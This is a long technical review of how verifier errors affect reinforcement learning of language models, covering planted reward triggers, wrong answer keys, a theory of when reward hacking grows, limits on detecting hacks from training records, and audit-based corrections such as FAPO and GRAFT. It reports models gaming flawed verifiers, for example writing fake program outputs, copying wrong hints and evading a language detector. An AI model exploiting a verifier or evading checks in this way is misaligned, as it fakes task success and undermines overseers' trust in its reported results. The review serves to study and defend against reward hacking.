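Llama-3.1-8B was less tolerant of errors. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, it fell to 0% on MATH-500 when rewards were reversed on only 30% of questions. J was 0.4, so Rad and colleagues' theory predicts slow learning instead of collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's weak reasoning. The errors may not be the only cause, since Plesner and colleagues found Llama 3.1 8B unstable even with a perfect verifier. Its score peaked at 0.658 early in training and then fell to 0.505. The derivation of J also relies on GRPO's group average, whereas Lv and colleagues used PPO, whose value model has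 no information about which questions will have their rewards reversed.

The effect of verifier errors also depends on the training setup. Gupta and Joshi describe a study with a KL penalty and no clipping in which random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The model trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a score of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct outputs, but the smaller one accepted more wrong outputs. They did only one training run per judge, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of errors from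 the effect of their pattern.

### Answer keys that repeat the model's mistakes

A wrong answer key causes a different kind of error, because it penalises the correct answer every time the question comes up and rewards one particular wrong answer. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied keys made from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own wrong answers. An earlier study had trained on such a set and reported that wrong labels alone worked almost as well as correct ones. When Zhu and Kang checked 20 of those labels, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and sometimes the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form. With GPT-5 Pro's help, they removed 16.4% of the set, which left 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

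They then trained the same model with GRPO in groups of 16. With only wrong keys, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct keys, 10.0 points lower on AIME problems and 8.5 points lower on AMC problems (from an easier American competition). A reward for merely putting an answer in a box worked about as well as the wrong keys. The gap grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. The model trained on wrong keys beat the untrained one on a single attempt, but its solve rate was up to 6.1 points lower when both had several attempts. Its responses were also shorter than those of the model trained on correct keys.

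Because the wrong answers came from the model itself, it could easily reproduce them. The average training reward was 149% higher with wrong answer keys than with correct ones, which makes the reward curve a misleading measure of progress.

J doesn't account for these results. If the key to a problem is wrong, the verifier rejects the correct answer and accepts some wrong ones, so J is negative. Rad and colleagues' theory then predicts collapse, but the model trained on its own mistakes still improved slightly on single attempts. Zhu and Kang also tried random whole numbers as keys. These seldom match any response, so J is just below zero, yet accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. The theory may fail here because it treats each problem separately. A model's mistakes on different problems may have little in common, while a habit such as boxing the answer earns reward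 on all of them. With random keys, nearly all reinforcement comes from accidental matches, and a lone match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87.

Zhu and Kang tested five modified versions of GRPO on data with 50% wrong keys, and none consistently did better than ordinary GRPO. One corrects the rewards for a known error rate, and it failed even when given the true rate. It assumes that errors occur independently of the question, but errors from a faulty key depend on the question.

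Naturally occurring mistakes also reduced accuracy. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them (62%). Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile the titles "good enough" and "destructive" by noting that the two papers study different kinds of error. The measured losses also differ less than the titles suggest. Wrong answer keys for 10% of problems lowered scores by 1.5 points, which is within the uncertainty of Plesner and colleagues' results. At 50%, wrong keys do less harm than randomly reversing rewards, because half the keys are still correct and even a wrong key gives no reward to most other wrong answers. Reversing half the rewards at random leaves no signal.

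### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison of error types. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, a task that a program can check perfectly. Each run used DAPO with four rollouts per problem for 500 steps. In each run, they introduced one kind of error into the verifier and used the perfect check to track the true reward. The table gives the share of new problems that each model solved in one attempt.

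| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
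| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues say that random errors only delay learning. Qwen's results fit this claim, but random rejections left OLMo 13.5 points behind at the end of training. J was 0.5 for both kinds of random error, yet false rejections reduced OLMo's performance more than false acceptances did. The division by σ predicts this difference for a model that is usually right, although false acceptances were slightly worse for Qwen.

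Both models coped well with systematic false rejections because they could learn to avoid them. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so almost no correct answer earned a reward at first. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that evaded the language detector. Learning then continued, though later than usual.

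Systematic false positives did much more harm. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, it accepted nearly all of the model's wrong answers by about step 50. Almost every rollout then received the same reward, and the model stopped learning before it could add accurately.

The two trigger words led to very different behavior. A model rewarded for "Certainly" began its response with the word, then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. It stopped improving because the verifier accepted everything, but it kept much of its ability. Given 16 attempts, Qwen solved 90.0% of the problems, compared with 91.0% after clean training. A model rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program, followed by a made-up output. It could not run the program, so the number was usually wrong. Given 16 attempts, Qwen solved 4.0% of the problems.

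These outcomes were stable across three random seeds, and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same pattern. But a planted error has an effect only if the model produces its trigger during training. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the error had no effect. Some triggers are also hard to produce reliably. When the verifier accepted any response whose length fell within a certain range, learning was only delayed in most runs.

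### Predicting the outcome from the trigger

To explain the difference between the two words, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger. They score each rollout with the perfect verifier, calculate its advantage as usual, and average this over the rollouts that contain the trigger:

conditional advantage = the sum of true advantages of rollouts with the trigger / the number of those rollouts

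Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct, so their true advantages are +1 and the others' are −1. If a trigger word appears in three correct rollouts and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5. If the word appears in one correct rollout and three wrong ones, its conditional advantage is −0.5. A positive value means that responses with the trigger tend to be better than the rest.

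They then repeated the experiment with three-word phrases, training a separate OLMo model for each of 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and about 30 with a negative one. Every phrase appeared in between 5% and 15% of the untrained model's responses. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

| Rewarded phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
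| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |

Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating the instructions, which contain those words, and gave no answer. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly died out, because correct reasoning without them spread first. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct reasoning, even when they started out rare. The verifier then accepted everything, and accuracy levelled off.

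Conditional advantage therefore predicts what happens if the trigger takes over, while initial frequency helps to predict whether it will. Gupta and Joshi say the loss follows the product of the two, but Egashira and colleagues plot them separately, and the four examples don't fit a product. The products for "let me verify" and "add the first" are both close to zero, yet the final rewards are 0.89 and 0.72. The products for "reason step by" and "let me verify" are both slightly negative, yet the outcomes are opposite. The pattern is also rough, because each phrase had only one run and a time limit ended 18 runs early.

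A trigger also has to earn the reward reliably. When the verifier accepted "python" responses only 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the error. This fits the rule that GRPO reinforces a method only while its success rate is above the group's mean reward. Fake programs that earn the reward half the time fall below that mean once the model gets more than half of the sums right by doing the arithmetic.

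### A stricter verifier with worse results

Egashira and colleagues next compared two verifiers that accepted approximate answers. One allowed errors in both directions. The other allowed errors in only one direction, so it accepted a smaller set of wrong answers and had a lower false-positive rate at the start, but it led to worse results, especially for OLMo.

Suppose the correct answer is 100. With a two-sided tolerance of 10%, the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, and a model that can't calculate exactly does best by aiming for 100. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, the same model does better by aiming for 105. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided rule pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate in this way. The one-sided verifier has the higher J before training, so J ranks the two verifiers wrongly here.

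Combining errors can change the outcome again. When the verifier accepted "Certainly" but rejected all English responses, Qwen switched to Chinese and so rarely used the word. The errors only delayed Qwen's training, but OLMo collapsed under the same rules.

### Alternating with a perfect verifier

If a perfect check takes too many resources to run at every step, a trainer could run it only occasionally. Egashira and colleagues alternated such a check with the faulty verifier. When verifier errors had capped accuracy, using the perfect check once every ten steps was enough that the errors only delayed learning. With the "python" trigger, training still collapsed at that rate, only a little more slowly. The researchers had to use the perfect check every second step to prevent the collapse.

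In most cases, the model kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty verifier then accepted every rollout, so all advantages on its steps were zero. From then on, the model learned only from the steps with the perfect verifier, which rewarded correct arithmetic. A trainer who returned to the faulty verifier alone would lose that signal, and a model that still writes the trigger can earn full reward without doing the arithmetic.

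### How far these results generalise

In their October 2026 review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi similarly find that random errors mostly slow learning, while wrongly accepted answers that the model can learn to produce may stop or reverse it. Systematic errors that the model can't trigger erode accuracy gradually or have little effect. They put wrong answer keys in this last group, along with leaky unit tests, which let some wrong programs pass (see "Effects on accuracy in ordinary training runs").

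Their figures for real verifiers show that J can be misleading on its own. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model acting as verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was about 0.50. If the errors were random, training would succeed with either verifier. But language-model judges often have triggers, which are particular outputs they accept whether or not the answer is correct. In one training run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of the outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

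These cases suggest that Egashira and colleagues' planted words are a reasonable stand-in for flaws in real judges. Their prediction method is harder to apply in practice, because it requires a perfect verifier to calculate the conditional advantage and a trainer who knows the trigger in advance. A judge's overall accuracy is a cruder guide, but it has some value. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which judges with at most 81% accuracy made a model worse than before training, while judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it.

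They also warn that the evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Most studies used mathematical tasks, and few trained models with more than 32 billion parameters. Some Qwen models may have been trained on popular test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though they also tested it on competition problems published after its release.

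It is unclear whether the reliance on Qwen makes verifier errors look more or less harmful than they are. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under random errors that Qwen models tolerated, so results from Qwen may make random errors look too harmless. But Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment in which two Qwen models learned to cheat after seeing a few examples of it, while Llama-3.1-8B cheated little or not at all. Results from Qwen may therefore overstate the danger that exploitable errors pose for other models.

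## When hacking grows, and what training records reveal about it

Egashira and colleagues could see accuracy collapse because they ran a perfect check alongside the faulty verifier. Most people who train models have only the faulty verifier. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) examines when incorrect responses that the verifier accepts displace correct ones, and whether anyone could detect this from the data a training run produces.

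### Rising reward with falling correctness

They divide responses into correct, wrong but accepted (which they call hacks) and rejected, and assume the verifier accepts every correct response. Total acceptance, p, is the share of responses the verifier accepts, which is also the average reward. The hacked share, q, is the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of all responses that are correct is therefore p(1 − q).

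Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of a model's responses and 20% of those are wrong, so 48% of all responses are correct. After more training, it accepts 80% and half of those are wrong, so only 40% are correct. Reward has risen while correctness has fallen, which meets Skalse and colleagues' strict definition of reward hacking. If the share of accepted responses that were wrong had risen only to 30%, the definition would not be met, because correctness would have risen to 56%.

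If p′ and q′ are the rates at which p and q change, correctness falls when

p × q′ > (1 − q) × p′

The left side is the correctness lost as more of the accepted responses are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained as more responses are accepted. At p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, a one-point rise in acceptance adds 0.8 points of correctness, so the hacked share must rise by more than 1.33 points to outweigh it.

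Moya and colleagues derive this for gradient flow, an idealised form of training in which the weights move continuously in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Reward never falls under gradient flow, and they prove that it must be rising whenever correctness is falling.

### What makes the hacked share grow

Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which the weights would have to move to make correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses more likely. (Each is the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability.) The logarithm of the odds q/(1 − q) then changes at the rate

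p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²]

As long as all three groups have some probability, p(1 − p) is positive, so the hacked share grows exactly when the bracket is positive.

The hack bias, q‖s_H − s_G‖², is never negative. If the directions stay the same, it grows with the hacked share, because accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses. The other term, leakage, measures whether moving from rejected to correct responses also favours accepted errors over correct responses. Leakage can be negative, in which case this move favours correct responses over accepted errors.

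In Moya and colleagues' simplest example, a prompt has one response of each kind, and each response has its own adjustable score. Leakage is then always −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows only if it is already above 50%:

| Correct | Accepted errors | Rejected | Hack bias | Hacked share | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 50% | 0.80 | 40%, falling | Rising |
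| 20% | 30% | 50% | 1.20 | 60%, rising | Rising |
| 20% | 70% | 10% | 1.56 | 78%, rising | Falling |

In the middle row, correct responses and accepted errors both replace rejected responses, so correctness still improves. In the last row, few rejected responses are left to replace, and accepted errors grow partly at the expense of correct responses. The more common kind of accepted response increases relative to the other, as in Rad and colleagues' model of two methods that succeed equally often.

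A language model uses the same weights for all its responses, so leakage can take other values. Moya and colleagues tested this in a small simulation with eight prompts, 48 possible responses to each, and weights shared between them. Acceptance started at two thirds and the hacked share at 30%, which gave an initial hack bias of 1.2. They then changed only the features of the rejected responses:

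| Initial leakage | What happened to correctness |
|---|---|
| +1 | Rose briefly, then fell |
| −1 | Rose for longer, then fell |
| −3 | Rose throughout |

Two models with the same acceptance and the same hacked share can therefore develop in opposite ways, depending on what their failures look like. The starting hacked share also mattered. With leakage at −1, correctness rose throughout when that share started at 10% and fell throughout when it started at 50%. A small neural network showed the same pattern.

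The formula applies only to a single moment in training, because the directions change as the model learns. It also leaves out clipping, the KL penalty and sampling noise. Under GRPO with large groups, the condition still holds for a single prompt, but dividing by the standard deviation could change the result across many prompts.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies similar mathematics to any trait of a model's responses. It uses the Price equation, which biologists use to relate the spread of a trait to its correlation with reproductive success. In a simulation of GRPO, the equation closely tracked the spread of a trait that was correlated with reward but earned none itself. A trait that no response displayed could not spread, however useful it would have been. Likewise, an accepted error cannot spread if no response contains it, as Egashira and colleagues found with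 their "python" trigger.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to cover misaligned traits in general, so its scope is broader than the hacked share. But measuring the pressure on a trait requires a way to recognise it, which is a problem if the trait is making errors that the verifier misses.

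### Three limits on verifier feedback

Suppose a model must write a program to sort a list, and no unit test includes a repeated number. Half of the accepted programs keep repeated numbers and half delete them. The programs that delete repeats were wrongly accepted if the developer wanted ordinary sorting, and the programs that keep them were wrongly accepted if the developer wanted a list of distinct values. If either would do, there are no errors.

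The training run is the same in all three cases. It starts from the same weights, and the model writes the same programs if the random draws are the same. The tests then return the same verdicts, so the algorithm makes the same update, and the same is true of each later step. Moya and colleagues use this reasoning to prove three results about any method that uses only the training record, which they define to include every prompt, response, verdict, weight, probability and gradient.

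No such method can reliably detect whether any accepted responses are wrong. It must give the same result when every accepted response is correct as when some are wrong, so it either raises a false alarm in the first case or misses the errors in the second. If the alarm is partly random, its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong isn't enough to identify them. The proof takes one possible set of correctness labels and reverses the label of every accepted response, as when the developer wants distinct values instead of ordinary sorting. Both sets include accepted errors, and both produce the same training record. Any prediction about an accepted response is right under one set and wrong under the other, so the chance of a mistake is 50% or more under at least one set.

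The last result, about control, is that no adjustment based only on the record can be guaranteed to make accepted errors rarer while keeping correct responses at least as common. The trainer doesn't know which responses are which, and reversing the labels turns every reduction in errors into a reduction in correct responses, so no adjustment can succeed under both sets of labels. This proof and the one about identification require the model to produce both correct responses and accepted errors under at least one possible set of labels.

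A KL penalty, one such adjustment, limits how far the model moves but not in which direction. If the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.02, for example, the probability of an accepted error can differ from the reference model's by at most 10 percentage points. This bound is useful if the reference model rarely makes such errors, but the penalty might also hold back an improvement.

### How much the premises matter

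The results allow any set of labels consistent with the verifier, including absurd ones. In practice, people know a lot about what counts as correct. Someone who reads "sort" in a prompt knows that repeated numbers should normally stay. Helff and colleagues caught lists presented as rules because they knew that a real rule should still hold when the names change. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), which studies synthetic tasks with an exact oracle, proposes an audit that detects a dangerous verifier before anyone trains against it.

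Moya and colleagues accept that a monitor with knowledge of the task may succeed. Their results show that successful monitoring depends on information from outside the reward data, and that logging more of the same data can't replace that information. A sudden jump in reward or a drop in response length can still be a helpful warning, but only because experience on other tasks has linked it to hacking.

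The growth analysis depends more than the limits do on the assumption that the verifier accepts every correct response. If the verifier rejects some correct responses, total correctness can fall because those rejected responses become rarer, even while accepted errors decline. The formula still describes the mix of accepted responses. The three limits still hold, because allowing for false rejections only adds to the sets of labels that fit the record.

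Developers also change their verifiers during training. Adding tests halfway through can lower the hacked share before the weights change, which the growth formula doesn't cover. The new tests can also supply the missing information, because a program that passed the old tests but fails a valid new one was wrongly accepted.

### If "correct" requires valid reasoning

If "correct" requires valid reasoning as well as the right answer, every flawed positive is an accepted error, and the same mathematics applies. The verdicts on the answers can't show whether flawed positives are becoming more common, however accurate the answer key is. Someone could find out by reading the saved responses, but judging the reasoning takes knowledge that the verifier doesn't provide.

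The growth formula also helps reconcile the optimistic and pessimistic arguments about outcome rewards. If flawed reasoning reaches the right answer only by luck, flawed attempts that succeed come from the same habits as flawed attempts that fail. If all the rejected responses are flawed attempts of this kind, s_H equals s_N and the bracket becomes −(1 − q)‖s_H − s_G‖². This is negative, so the share of flawed positives falls even if it starts at 90%. Wen and colleagues expect sound reasoning to gain in this situation.

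Now suppose the flawed method is a reliable shortcut and the rejected responses are mostly derivations that went wrong. These failed derivations come from the same habits as the successful ones, so s_N is close to s_G, leakage is close to zero, and the hack bias makes the share of flawed positives grow. Both cases follow from the formula, although Moya and colleagues don't discuss them. The two cases suggest that a trainer who finds many flawed positives should also read the rejected responses, to see whether they resemble the flawed successes or the sound ones.

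### A small model that already knew the hack

Moya and colleagues tested their predictions by training Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on a digit-replacement task. Each prompt gives six digits, all 1s and 2s, and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair. If 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, then 121221 becomes 122112212112. The verifier checks only the last two digits of the answer. Every prompt also contains a hint that is wrong except for its last two digits, such as 111111111112 in this example, so copying the hint always earns the reward.

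The researchers taught the model to copy the hint before reinforcement learning, so it didn't have to discover this during that stage. They fine-tuned it first on correct solutions, then on examples that copied the hint, and finally on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers. They then ran GRPO without a KL penalty for 20 rounds, each with two prompts and eight responses per prompt.

On test prompts, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% and the hacked share rose from 56.2% to 97.8%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same changes occurred with all five random seeds and with a second starting model, trained on a different mixture, where correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

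This is clear reward hacking under the strict definition. It also shows why a verifier's initial error rate can be a poor guide to how training will go. Before training, the verifier accepted about 56% of wrong answers, which gives a Youden's index of 0.44. Random errors at that level should only slow learning. By the end of training, it accepted over 99% of wrong answers, because nearly all of them were copies of the hint.

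The experiment is much weaker evidence about how often hacking arises in ordinary training. The researchers taught the model the hack and put a ready-made wrong answer in every prompt. In both starting models, more than half of the accepted responses were already errors, so the language-model runs don't test whether a rare hack would spread or die out. Each run also used only 320 responses.

### Using audits to correct training

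An audit checks whether an accepted response is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate h, the direction of weight change that makes accepted errors more likely, and then move the weights the opposite way. This may also make correct responses less likely, because both kinds of response depend on the same weights.

Their solution, projected audit correction, removes the part of h that would change total acceptance. If g is the direction that raises acceptance fastest, the correction is

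−λ × [h − (g·h / ‖g‖²) × g]

where λ (lambda) sets its strength. To a first approximation, this correction leaves acceptance unchanged. Accepted responses are either correct or errors, so whatever probability the correction takes from the errors goes to correct responses.

The guarantee holds only if the audits cover every accepted error that the model might produce, or at least give a direction that opposes the errors they miss. The correction must also keep outweighing the verifier's pressure toward errors as the model changes. If that pressure persists, the theorem bounds the hacked share but doesn't guarantee that it falls to zero.

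In the language-model experiment, the researchers audited each accepted response with a fixed probability. When they audited a quarter of them, they counted each error they found four times, which gives the right direction on average but adds noise. They compared the projected correction with a raw one that uses h unchanged:

| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
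| Before GRPO | n/a | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Raw correction | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Raw correction | Half | 97.2% | 1.9% |
| Projected correction | Half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Raw correction | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The audits made a large difference. With the projected correction, an average of 72 audits per run worked nearly as well as 293. The projection did not improve the final results, and the raw correction had slightly higher average correctness at every audit rate. With full auditing, the projected version learned faster, reaching 85.0% correctness after five rounds compared with 65.6% for the raw correction, but these intermediate tests used only eight prompts.

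The comparison leaves out the obvious alternative of using the audit verdicts as the reward. A trainer who audits every accepted response has a perfect verifier and could do this. The audits here made no mistakes because a program could compute the right answer. Audits of reasoning would have to rely on people or on judges like Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrongly flagged many sound solutions.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), which studies corrections to the reward itself, recommends penalizing a caught error instead of giving it a reward of zero. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight earns a reward of 1 through an error that the grader accepts, and the other seven fail. If an audit changes that rollout's reward to 0, all eight rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. If the audit changes it to −1, the rollout's advantage goes from +2.65 to −2.65, and the update makes the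 error less likely.

The paper also recommends auditing whole groups, starting with those in which the fewest rollouts passed, because a response wrongly marked as passing is reinforced most there if the audit doesn't catch it. It advises against scaling up individual rewards to compensate for unaudited responses when the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation. The added randomness reduced correctness in one of the two test environments. Small audit budgets suppressed hacking in both environments, but the stronger verifier took few resources to run and was assumed to be reliable. The measures used to make these decisions also failed to detect a drift in response length.

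Penalising detected hacks can push the model toward hacks the auditor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) propose GRAFT, which instead confines what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters that the trainer deletes after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, deleting these parameters prevented hacks, including some that the monitors couldn't detect, and the model still learned the intended task.

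## Effects on accuracy in ordinary training runs

Egashira and colleagues planted errors in their verifier, and Moya and colleagues taught their model a hack before reinforcement learning began. Standard training problems and unit tests already contain flaws, and two experiments have measured how much these affect accuracy. In mathematics, penalising correct answers reached through flawed reasoning raised final scores by several points. In programming, replacing a weak set of unit tests with a far larger one made almost no difference to accuracy on new tasks.

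### Flawed positives in mathematics training

Ding and colleagues first measured how often three open models reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. The models attempted problems from DAPO-Math, a training set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and another model, Qwen3-32B, judged their solutions. It found flaws in 20% to 40% of the solutions with correct answers.

In one example, from AIME 2024, Alice chooses a set A of positive integers, and Bob lists every finite, non-empty set of positive integers whose largest element is in A. Bob's list has 2,024 sets, and the task is to find the sum of the elements of A. The correct set is {4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11}, whose elements add up to 55. Qwen2.5-Math-7B used a wrong formula for the number of sets, failed to reach 2,024 with any set it tried, and settled on the numbers from 1 to 10, which also add up to 55.

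The researchers then trained this model with GRPO. Its accuracy rose steadily, while the share of flawed positives among its correct answers stayed near 30%, so both sound solutions and flawed positives became more common. If accuracy rose from 30% to 60%, for example, sound solutions would go from 21% to 42% of all responses and flawed positives from 9% to 18%. The constant share is surprising because, in another of their measurements, flawed positives were most common on problems a model seldom solved and much rarer on those it usually solved. This suggests that the share should have fallen as the model improved.

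In a preliminary trial, Ding and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to detect flawed positives and gave those it detected the same reward as wrong answers. The trained model's AIME 2024 score rose more slowly at first than with an ordinary outcome reward, but ended higher. They conclude that flawed positives help early in training, when the model can't yet produce many sound solutions, but hold it back later.

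### A penalty that depends on the group

Ding and colleagues built FAPO (flawed-aware policy optimisation) on this idea. It gives a correct response with sound reasoning a reward of 1 and a wrong response −1. A flawed positive earns 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty. By default λ is 1, so a flawed positive earns 0.

Whether training reinforces it then depends on the rest of the group. If s is the share of sound responses and w the share of wrong ones, the group's mean reward is s − w. A reward of 0 is above this mean when wrong responses outnumber sound ones, and below it when sound responses outnumber wrong ones. The number of flawed positives doesn't affect the sign. In a group of eight, the advantages work out as follows:

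| Sound / flawed / wrong | Sound | Flawed | Wrong | Any correct response under an outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 2 / 4 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 | +1.00 |
| 3 / 2 / 3 | +1.15 | 0 | −1.15 | +0.77 |
| 4 / 2 / 2 | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 | +0.58 |
| 6 / 2 / 0 | +0.58 | −1.73 | none | 0 |

The switch happens separately for each problem, without a schedule, so a model can still gain from flawed successes on a hard problem while it unlearns them on an easier one.

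For other values of λ, the sign changes when s/w exceeds 2/λ − 1. Ding and colleagues tested several settings with the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 32.1 without a penalty, 34.6 when the penalty began at two sound responses per wrong one, 36.8 at equal numbers, and 39.6 at one sound response per two wrong ones. (The paper prints λ = −1/3 for the last setting, which would reward flawed reasoning. This is probably a misprint, since the formula gives 4/3.) The model did better the earlier the penalty began, which weakens the case for waiting as long as the default setting does to penalize flawed positives.

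Ding and colleagues also argue that FAPO makes training more stable. Once sound responses outnumber wrong ones by more than three to one, they say, the penalty raises the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which shrinks the advantages. But the penalty also lowers the mean reward, which can make a sound response's advantage larger overall. In a group with six sound responses, one flawed and one wrong, a sound response has an advantage of +0.54 under FAPO and +0.38 under an outcome reward. Their argument therefore doesn't explain the smoother learning curves they report.

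### Training a detector that could guess

Running Qwen3-32B on every correct response would slow training too much, so Ding and colleagues trained a smaller detector, starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Before this training, the smaller model caught 97.9% of the flawed answers on a benchmark of correct answers with known flaws, but about 31% of its flags were false alarms, often over trivial issues such as an unsimplified fraction.

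For training data, they collected solutions with correct final answers from various Llama and Qwen models and had Qwen3-32B locate the first error in each. They kept an example only if three separate judgements agreed on the location. At first, the detector's reward was +1 for correctly saying whether a solution was flawed and −1 otherwise. This label-level reward had the same problem the detector was meant to solve, because the detector could often guess the label without finding the error.

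The remedy was to subtract points when the detector named the wrong step. If a ten-step solution first goes wrong at step 4 and the detector names step 7, the detector loses 3/10 of a point and earns 0.7. The resulting detector caught 91.4% of flawed solutions, and 12.5% of its flags were false alarms. Its F1 score was 0.89, compared with 0.88 for Qwen3-32B, which had supplied its labels. The detector added less than 20% to training time.

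Ding and colleagues tried giving the mathematics model a more detailed reward, based on the share of steps before its first error. The model learned to write only the steps it was confident about and skip the rest, and its progress stalled after some early gains.

### What the penalty achieved

The main comparison used Qwen2.5-32B, with groups of eight and the same GRPO settings in both runs:

| Test | Outcome reward | FAPO |
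|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% |
| AMC | 85.0% | 91.6% |
| MATH | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 28.6% | 33.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 51.0% | 53.1% |

FAPO scored higher on every test, including those in programming and science, although all the training problems were mathematical. It also led at nearly every checkpoint during training, so the result does not depend on a lucky choice of stopping point. Memorised answers can't explain the gain on AIME 2025, which was held after the model's release. But each year's AIME has only 30 questions, so the gains of 3.5 and 4.0 points mean about one more correct answer each. Ding and colleagues report no repeated runs to show how much the scores vary by chance.

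With the penalty, the share of correct answers that Qwen3-32B judged flawed fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on AIME 2024, from 10.9% to 1.7% on AIME 2025 and from 45.7% to 42.0% on the multiple-choice GPQA-Diamond. Qwen3-32B had also supplied the detector's training labels, so its judgments were likely to favor what the detector rewarded. A human check of 20 answers per test in each condition found flaws in 15 of 60 answers without the penalty and 9 of 60 with it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

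### Sounder reasoning or a stronger judge?

FAPO's gains, if real, could come from removing flawed reasoning or from Qwen3-32B's knowledge. Qwen3-32B is from a newer generation than the two models that Ding and colleagues trained, and the detector passes on Qwen3-32B's assessment of every correct answer. The mathematics model did worse with the untrained detector, but this fits both explanations, because a better detector identifies flaws more accurately and also reflects Qwen3-32B's assessments more closely. The detector conveys very little information, though, because the model being trained never sees a corrected solution and receives only a lower reward.

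The last row of the advantage table suggests another possible cause. When all eight answers are correct, an outcome reward produces no update, but FAPO still does if the detector flags some of them. These extra updates on easy problems could raise accuracy by themselves. Ding and colleagues did not try penalising randomly chosen correct answers at the same rate, which would test whether the choice of answers matters. They also did not have the model judge its own solutions, which would test whether the judge must be stronger than the model.

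Son, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, tried to improve reasoning without a trained judge. Their method gives each correct response a bonus for resembling the other responses in its group, measured by shared words and similar meaning. The idea came from a blind comparison of 126 pairs of correct solutions. Each pair contained the solutions to one problem that most and least resembled the others. The reasoning was unsound in 22% of the most similar solutions and 35% of the least similar.

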